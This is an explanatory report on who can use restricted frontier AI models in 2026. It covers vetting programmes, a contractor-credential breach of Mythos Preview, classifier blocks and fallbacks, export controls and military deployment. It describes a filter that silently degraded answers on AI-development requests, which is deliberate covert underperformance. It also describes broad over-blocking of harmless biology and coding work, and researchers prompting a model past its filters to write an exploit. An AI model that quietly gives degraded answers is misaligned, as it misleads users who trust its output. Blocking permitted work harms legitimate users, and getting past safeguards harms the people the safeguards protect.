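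That contrast has since faded. OpenAI now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for everyday defence and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. Blue users get fewer refusals from some older models, but the standard safeguards still apply when they use GPT-6.2 Astra. Red users get fewer refusals from Astra as well, and they need a further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can't apply for Red. Anthropic has opened its lowest tier to individuals, so both companies now run light checks on many users and thorough checks on a few.

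Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. It prioritised governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). The first model offered was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google promoted partly for its low running cost.

Google gave a selected group of security specialists access to the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and planned to add Fairwind partners next, according to *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports that Google wanted to evaluate its safeguards and gather feedback from these users. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the release to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November in *Gemini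 4 Carbon is now available*. The specialists therefore had a head start of 13 days. That is long enough to test a model's filters but leaves defenders little time to fix the flaws they find, since Anthropic reported that repairing one serious flaw took two weeks on average.

The table compares the three programmes as their own pages describe them. The entries for Google come mainly from Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

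| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Google |
| Who can apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier only | Organisations and governments; adult individuals for Blue only | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team |
| Checks on applicants | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; business registration for organisations; proof of security work for Red Team Access | Identity and "trust" verification; questions about the applicant's security work | Background checks on the organisation's security history and ethical record |
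| Published criteria | Detailed requirements for each tier | General factors, such as risk and intended use | Priority groups, but no full list of criteria |
| Who may use the model | Up to 75 people per organisation for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access | Users and projects that the customer's administrator selects | Internal security teams only |

### Access through a contractor

Glasswing's restrictions failed on the first day. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since its announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The members guessed the model's online location using information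 about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the forum's members had obtained Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

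The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, so the known harm was small. The monitoring failure looks more serious, because the group used a restricted model regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. They got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so more careful vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have stopped them.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easy this breach had been. The current limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation should reduce the risk from partners' employees.

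Although some intruders got through, the restriction kept the model from most criminals, whereas general release without adequate filters would have made it available to all of them. The intruders could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found them.

### Defenders left outside

AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. About 200 organisations had Mythos at that point, at most one for every thousand likely to need such capabilities.

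The best argument for such a short list is that repairs to shared software reach people who never had access. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. But these repairs don't fix software that only one organisation uses. Suppose a small hospital runs an appointment system that a local contractor wrote for it. No Glasswing partner will scan that code, so the hospital would have to find the flaws itself, probably with a weaker public model. Claude Security and the lowest verification tier now offer such organisations some help, if they have a paid plan and someone who can make the repairs.

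Foreign organisations faced further obstacles. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* carried a TechCrunch report that the countries in the June expansion included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* said ENISA's terms were apparently still under negotiation. Ten days after the expansion, the export control directive showed that a decision in Washington could cut off even admitted partners from the model.

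Security is a reason to be cautious about giving foreign agencies access to Mythos, since an agency that can scan its own software for vulnerabilities can also look for them in someone else's. American agencies with access could do the same, though, and countries without access still run much of the same software.

### Selection without published criteria

Anthropic published no admission criteria when it launched Glasswing. In June it said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, but it declined to name the 150 new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it had passed over equally important organisations or favoured its business partners. Three of the eleven named members, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through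 their clouds. An impartial selector would probably have chosen them anyway because they run so much of the world's computing, but outsiders couldn't judge the rest of the list this way.

Secrecy had some advantages. Thieves could have used a full list of members to choose which companies to target, and drawing up formal criteria would have taken time when Anthropic wanted repairs to start quickly. These reasons justify hiding names better than hiding criteria, and they weakened as the programme grew.

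The October guide largely answers the complaint. A penetration-testing firm can see from it, for instance, that a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability qualifies it for consideration. A smaller firm without either can offer two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. Anthropic still reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the guide offers no appeal to anyone outside the company. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. For now, the companies that sell the models choose who gets them, with the US government involved in Anthropic's top tier.

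## What consumers and ordinary businesses get

Anyone outside the vetting programmes can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5.2 but stricter filters. What customers get also depends on their plan, their effort setting, and whether they use one of Anthropic's apps or connect their own software to the model.

### Plans, limits and effort

Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets out who can use Fable, apart from temporary launch offers:

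| Plan | Access to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Free | None |
| Pro; standard seats on Team and older Enterprise plans | Pay-as-you-go credits on top of the subscription |
| Max and Ultra; premium seats on Team and older Enterprise plans | Up to half of the weekly usage limit, then credits |
| Usage-based Enterprise plans; developer interface | Standard price per token |

A Max subscription includes five times the Pro plan's usage, both per five-hour period and per week. All Claude models share this allowance, and Fable uses it up faster than the others.

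Pro subscribers had Fable 5 at no extra cost for about three weeks in total. Anthropic included it in their plans at launch on 9 June but warned that demand would be high and hard to predict. Three days later, the US export control directive cut off access. The offer resumed on 1 July and ended on 19 July, and since then they have had to buy credits to use Fable.

Effort settings control how long a model reasons before it answers, and the default varies by product. Fable 5.1, the September version, started at high effort in the programming tool Claude Code but at medium on the Claude website, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Website users who keep the default should therefore expect somewhat weaker performance than Anthropic's published scores suggest. But even at low or medium effort, Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 at a much lower cost.

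### Applications and the developer interface

A chat application includes much more than a model. Anthropic's apps supply tools, store the conversation and add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, links to a copy of the Fable 5.2 system prompt that is 950,000 characters long.

A developer interface, or API, lets a company's own software send requests to the model. The company writes its own instructions, connects its own tools and pays by the token. At Fable 5.2's standard price, summarising a 20,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens costs 16 cents for the input and 4 cents for the output. An API suits a business that wants to process thousands of contracts overnight, but the business has to handle problems, including blocked requests, that an app would handle for it.

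Employees of large companies may have to wait for their employer to enable a new model after Anthropic releases it. On Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 was off by default at launch, but administrators could enable it. After seven days, Anthropic enabled it for staff who already had another Fable model, unless the administrator had opted out.

Large customers can also negotiate over privacy in ways that consumers can't. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is testing a system with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe that keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated safety checks there. Eligible businesses can use Fable without data retention until they adopt the system, while other customers have to accept the usual 30 days.

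### A harmless request and a blocked one

Suppose that in July 2026 the owner of a small online shop asks Fable 5, in Anthropic's app, why her checkout page adds sales tax twice. Classifiers check the request for signs of misuse before Fable answers. They find none, so Fable examines her code and explains the mistake. The classifiers can also stop an answer that becomes dangerous partway through. Her answer is as good as one from Mythos 5, because the two models have the same weights and the classifiers do not intervene.

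She then reads that an old plug-in on her site has a security flaw. She asks Fable to write a program that exploits it, to see whether her shop is at risk. A classifier flags the request and Fable doesn't answer. The app sends the same request to Claude Opus 4.8, tells her that the model has changed, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Constellation Research. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, so it may refuse too.

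The block can affect the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's help page, the app stays on Opus until the user changes the model back. If the shop owner returns to her tax problem in the same conversation, the weaker model will answer unless she switches back. Even if she does, the classifiers may react again to the earlier request for an exploit, which is still in the conversation. Editing that message often helps. She can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation and lets her decide what to do next.

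Through the developer interface, the same request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A sample response from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an empty answer and the category "cyber". The shop's software has to detect the refusal and send the request to another model. If nobody has programmed it to do so, the user may see a blank reply.

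Anthropic charges for some of these refusals. When it blocks a request before the model has produced any output, it charges for biology requests but not for cybersecurity ones. The company says it charges for biology requests, and for attempts to copy the model or get help with frontier AI development, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose these categories because its filters make the fewest mistakes in them, but a student whose harmless biology question is blocked by mistake is still charged.

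The fallback system also complicates independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded a change of model in a separate log and not in the answer itself. To measure Fable 5's performance, testers had to search the logs for tasks that Opus 4.8 had completed. A score that mixes the two models is a poor measure of Fable 5's ability, but it better reflects what customers can do with the public product. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported after the launch that, with Opus 4.8's fallback answers included, Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on the overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

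### False positives

Anthropic deliberately blocks requests like the shop owner's request for an exploit, which it calls dual-use. The shop owner meant no harm, but a thief could have sent the same words, and the classifier can't tell the two apart. The request is therefore not quite a false positive, which is a harmless request that the filter blocks by mistake.

It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the dangerous subjects, so that a request has to look very clearly safe before the classifier lets it through. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), because someone who tricks the classifier into a small error will probably get only help that falls inside the margin, most of which is harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much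 larger than for any earlier model.

At launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this average is a poor guide to how often any particular user triggers them. For example, if 100 people held ten sessions each and five of them were biologists who triggered the filters every time, the filters would trigger in 5% of sessions (50 of 1,000), but the other 95 people would never encounter them.

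Biologists had the most trouble with Fable 5 because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. Medical research often involves dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company chose to block too much rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the filter.

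Anthropic has since made one filter stricter and then narrowed the filters in stages. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. Fable 5.1 then let users look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

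Fable 5.2 reduced blocks again in November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology. If the successive reductions compound, about 9 biology blocks remain for every 100 at launch, and about 16 cybersecurity blocks for every 100 under the stricter July filter. Both figures are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions in different products and periods. Neither figure measures how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

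Fewer blocks could mean that the filter is more accurate or that it is weaker. Anthropic says the Fable 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. It had commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, and it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This is some reason to believe accuracy improved, although Anthropic selected the testers and reported the result.

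### The filter that users couldn't see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards weakened the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notice to the user. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed this, Fortune (2026) reported the day after launch. A programmer building the systems that train large models could therefore receive a deliberately poor answer and believe it was the model's best work.

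This is worse for the user than an open refusal, because a programmer who trusts a weakened answer from Fable may spend days looking for the fault in the wrong place instead of asking another model or a colleague. According to Willison, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" after a strong public reaction and said flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. He welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

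Anthropic also limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities during training. It held back gains in designing language models and in optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and Fable 5.2 is now roughly level with Opus 5.5 in both areas. Because this limit is in the weights rather than in a filter, organisations vetted for Mythos 5.2 face the same restriction on these tasks as the public.

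### Where the public has the best model

For most work outside the blocked subjects, a paying customer can use one of the strongest models available outside the companies that develop them. The table compares Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday tasks, and with the highest-scoring competitor in Anthropic's benchmark results. The figures are percentages except in the last row, which gives ratings from head-to-head comparisons.

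| Task and test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Best listed competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 53.9 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 81.5 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4 | 64.4 | 72.5 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 (GPT-6 Astra) |
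| Office work (AA-Briefcase v1.1) | 1785 | 1800 | 1611 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

Fable has a large advantage on the freelance projects, which are long and varied, but only a small one at operating a computer. In the office-work comparisons, the cheaper everyday model did slightly better. thezvi likewise thinks that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Paying for Fable therefore makes little difference to somebody who wants help with a letter, but may matter a great deal to a company moving a large program to a new system.

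No single company offers the public the best model for everything. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released to consumers in November, scored higher on business workflows. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra since Anthropic made these comparisons. Within Anthropic's own range, the top tier hasn't always scored highest. In the results published with Fable 5.1, the older Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, behind Opus 5 at 52.3%.

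The same test directly measures how much the filters reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which the safeguards intervened and an Opus model took over. A five-point loss on a general programming test is noticeable, and it would have affected people who had no interest in hacking. In the November results, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the scientific research test was less than one point.

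The public clearly doesn't have the best model for penetration testing, writing exploits or most research biology. Checking one's own source code for flaws is now an intermediate case, because Fable is allowed to do it but Anthropic's published scores are for Mythos. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic calls the two models roughly equal on its other tests of this skill. A small firm checking its own code with Fable may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than the rediscovery scores suggest, if it only needs to find the flaws.

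These comparisons cover only released models. While Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, its own staff may have something better.

### The order against foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable lasted 18 days. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

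Online services commonly restrict access by country, using the customer's location or billing address. Those checks would not have been enough to enforce the order, which covered, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago whose connection and credit card could look just like those of an American colleague. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

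The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune reported. For a few days, approved organisations had the less restricted model while the public had neither. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the Mythos and Fable models no longer needed an export licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

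The order is therefore no longer in force, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to the public. Nationality still mattered for the restricted models. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was working with the government to give others access, including some abroad.

Anthropic's account casts doubt on how much danger the order averted. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the same exploit demonstration, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale, but other researchers could repeat this kind of test. Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also caused the extra false positives in July.

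The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. A business outside the United States that depends on Fable now has a reason to keep a second supplier. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so in June another Claude model would also have worked as a backup.

### Open-weight models

Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so people who run them on their own hardware don't face account suspensions, fallback models or 30-day data retention.

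The task was easy enough for Haiku 4.5, so Kimi K2.7's success in this test doesn't mean that it had caught up with Fable 5. Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models is a better guide to the gap. By that estimate, an open-weight model as good at hacking as April's Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027.

Users can run an open-weight model without any filters, so a developer that wants to keep the model from helping attackers has to limit its abilities during training, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2's AI research skills. Restoring a missing ability is harder than removing a filter, but a skilled user with the right data and enough computing power could train some of it back in.

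Such limits also affect defenders. Anthropic can withhold hacking help from the public and still give it to a bank's security team through Mythos. But everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights, so any ability its developer removes to hinder criminals is also unavailable to the bank.

The choice between Fable and an open-weight model depends mostly on how much control a business needs. A law firm that must keep client files on its own computers may prefer an open-weight model, even one several months behind the frontier. It would have to buy or rent the hardware, maintain the system and provide its own safeguards. A firm without such requirements can get a stronger model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google if it accepts that the supplier, and sometimes the US government, can change or withdraw the service.

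## How commercial models reach military networks

Much of the frontier AI that the US military uses comes from companies that also sell it to civilian customers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes commercial models on classified systems and in unclassified office tools. Staff cannot use the public websites for official work because restricted information has to stay on approved systems, so the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gets separate versions for its own networks.

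### From contract to network

The process begins with a contract. In summer 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The developer and the department then prepare a government version of the model.

Preparation of ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, for military networks began in February 2026. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official calling such preparation "arduous". The team has to find computing power, keep track of each user's security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the closed environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could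 get in or the model could get out.

A model running in a separate environment may have the same weights as the public version. The Department of War did not identify the GPT version used in ChatGPT Mil in its launch announcement, so the name alone doesn't show whether military users have a newer or older model than the public.

Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle can supply the computers that run models for the government, and software contractors can build models into their own products. Claude reached classified systems as part of software from the data company Palantir.

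Finally, security officials must accredit the system for a particular kind of information. The department sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. In the table below, the levels come from DefenseScoop and the networks come from IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. The match between the two is approximate.

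| Information | Impact Level | Main network | Connected to the internet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled unclassified: not secret, but with limits on who may see it | 5 | NIPRNet | Yes |
| Secret | 6 | SIPRNet | No |
| Top secret | 7 | JWICS | No |

Isolating a military network protects secrets but slows software updates. A developer can replace a consumer model overnight because it runs on servers the developer controls. On an isolated network, someone inside has to bring in the new version, install it and satisfy the accreditation rules. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* notes that these barriers can also stop a supplier from fixing bugs or correcting harmful behaviour.

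Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it could not see its models and had no "kill switch" for them after the Pentagon deployed them, though the Pentagon could test a model before deployment. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, since the government was accusing it of interfering in military operations, but its account fits the way isolated networks work.

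### How long approval takes

Newer AI suppliers have said that the military now gets them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World as *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The suppliers said the change came after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, when the military urgently needed alternatives.

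Other evidence suggests that the faster process isn't yet standard. In September the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that an authority to operate, the formal approval for a system, could still take up to 18 months (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). Even the unclassified ChatGPT Mil launched on 31 August, more than six months after work on it began. In June, an OpenAI official had expected it to launch in early July.

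On 27 October Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, ordered a study of the remaining obstacles. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will examine physical facilities, purchasing rules, suppliers' access to networks and whether several parts of the department could share one security approval. It may take a year. Some suppliers have probably had fast treatment, but such a broad review suggests that the department has not solved the problem for everyone.

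At the current pace of releases, even a three-month approval can leave military users with an outdated model. If approval of GPT-6 Astra had started when its system card came out on 3 September, they would have received the model in early December, when the public already had GPT-6.2 Astra. An 18-month approval would have lasted until March 2028. The delay is shorter if officials approve the environment once and can then change the model inside it. Michael has mentioned military users trying "newer versions" of ChatGPT, so at least some updates reach them.

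### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the department's main portal for AI work on unclassified information. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026, the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model supplied under the name Starshield AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had also planned to add Claude before the dispute with Anthropic.

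More than 1.3 million people had used the portal by 1 May, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. By the end of August, the total had passed 1.7 million, out of more than 3 million personnel, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

These totals include everyone who has ever used the portal, even once. The department also reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. If that means between 20 and 100 million, the average user sent about 3 to 15 prompts a month. Some people must have used it far more, but most can't have used it constantly at work.

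Staff use the portal mainly for paperwork. ChatGPT Mil lets them chat, upload files, organise projects and save customised assistants for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. OpenAI suggested that logistics staff could use it to reconcile supply records and draft transport requests. One defence official told Nextgov that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power.

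BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported in February that some early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award nominations, while others doubted that it could do much more than a commercial chatbot. The portal offered only Gemini then, so these opinions don't cover the products added in August.

### Maven and the replacement of Claude

The Maven Smart System, which directly supports military operations, grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017. Palantir became its main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018. Maven combines sensor data and intelligence reports in one interface, where users can identify targets, compare possible responses and follow the results. It has replaced six to ten older systems, by Stanley's count, and is spreading into logistics, budgeting and troop readiness. The Pentagon has set aside $2.3 billion for it in 2027, according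 to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports that the Marine Corps, which used to limit Maven to selected units on SIPRNet, has opened it to all units.

Claude was one part of this larger system. According to an October BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran.

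Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment and had no connection to "effectors", the military term for weapons and other means of acting on a target.

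US officials said Maven helped identify and strike more than 2,000 targets during the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, or about 21 an hour. That figure covers the whole system and everyone using it, so it doesn't show how many of those targets Claude helped find.

The department began to remove Claude in late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its use. Accounts conflict on how quickly it succeeded. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had switched to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of classified work had moved. But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and several sources described it as embedded in Maven. Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions while some users kept Claude, though nobody has confirmed this. On 5 October the department told the BBC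 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said on CBS that the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). He also said the change had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the system, so he isn't an impartial judge. Kahn thought the time it took to remove Anthropic's models showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

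Users' opinions of the replacements also conflict. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up. Neither account includes a test of the models on the same work.

### The agreements of 1 May 2026

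On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks. Michael said depending on any single supplier had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often.

The companies supply different parts of the system. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply their own closed models (SpaceX's is Grok), while Nvidia and the start-up Reflection supply open-weight models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly supply the cloud infrastructure that models run on. The department did not publish a list of each company's products, so this breakdown is based on Michael's description of his suppliers and on the companies' known businesses.

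An agreement did not mean a model was ready to use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some companies were already under contract while others were still settling the details. The department gave no delivery dates or prices. DefenseScoop couldn't establish which companies already had full authorisation. At least one did, since xAI had won approval for classified use in late February, becoming the second company to do so after Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

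### Does the military have the strongest AI?

Public evidence supports the claim that some military and intelligence users can do things with frontier models that the public can't, but not that the US military has a better general-purpose model than anyone else. A secret government model is possible, but neither Michael's nor Kahn's remarks suggest that the military was ahead. Michael has described the department as worried about its suppliers falling behind the frontier. Kahn called the May agreements "long overdue" and said they would give Pentagon users the same capabilities civilians have in everyday life.

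The strongest evidence that the military gets frontier models before the public comes from the NSA, a Defense Department agency. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview by 1 May, more than five weeks before the public could use any model of that class. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a June Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, guiding its use of Mythos for offensive cyber operations and customising the model for particular tasks. The newspaper could not establish whether the NSA had used Mythos in live attacks.

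This gave the agency an advantage over ordinary customers, especially in hacking, but Project Glasswing's partners and Anthropic's own staff also had Mythos Preview, the strongest model. The NSA's customised versions may have been better than theirs at the agency's work, but no outsider has compared them. In October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products but did not address the NSA separately, so it is unclear whether the agency still has Mythos.

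Lifting safeguards can greatly help a military user with tasks that the public version refuses, such as writing an exploit. The five-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in general programming suggests that it helps much less with other tasks. Military contracts don't remove every limit. OpenAI says its contracts with the department still rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

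Secret data is probably the military's largest advantage over consumers, who can't ask even the best model about classified drone footage. Combining data can also produce knowledge that no single document contains. In a hypothetical example reported by MeriTalk, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described an AI system that could use maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans to predict which units will struggle over the next 60 days. He warned that the prediction might be more sensitive than any of the records behind it. That risk gives security officials a reason to limit the data a model can access.

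Those limits can make military AI much less useful for ordinary work. One US official told DefenseScoop reporter Vincent in September that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing tools: GenAI.mil offered no API, couldn't work inside an email inbox and didn't let the official build agents.

This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it may not apply to other jobs. It also partly conflicts with the department's count of hundreds of thousands of agents created by GenAI.mil users by May. The department and this user may mean different things by "agent". A saved assistant that answers questions about travel rules can count as one, but it can't open a mailbox, find the relevant messages and act on them. Still, at least one user disagreed with Stanley, who was telling audiences in May that the portal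 offered "the full user experience".

A paying civilian may therefore be better off than a military office worker whose model is about as strong. If an intelligence analyst using Maven had the same model as the civilian, the analyst would still do better at finding a missile launcher, though the civilian might do better at clearing an inbox.

### Results from military users

The clearest reported gain comes from the Army's 101st Airborne Division. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, said in November that an agent built by his team had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The team worked in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, beside the soldiers who would use it. Hetrick said another agent, for a White House task force on the football World Cup, had cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

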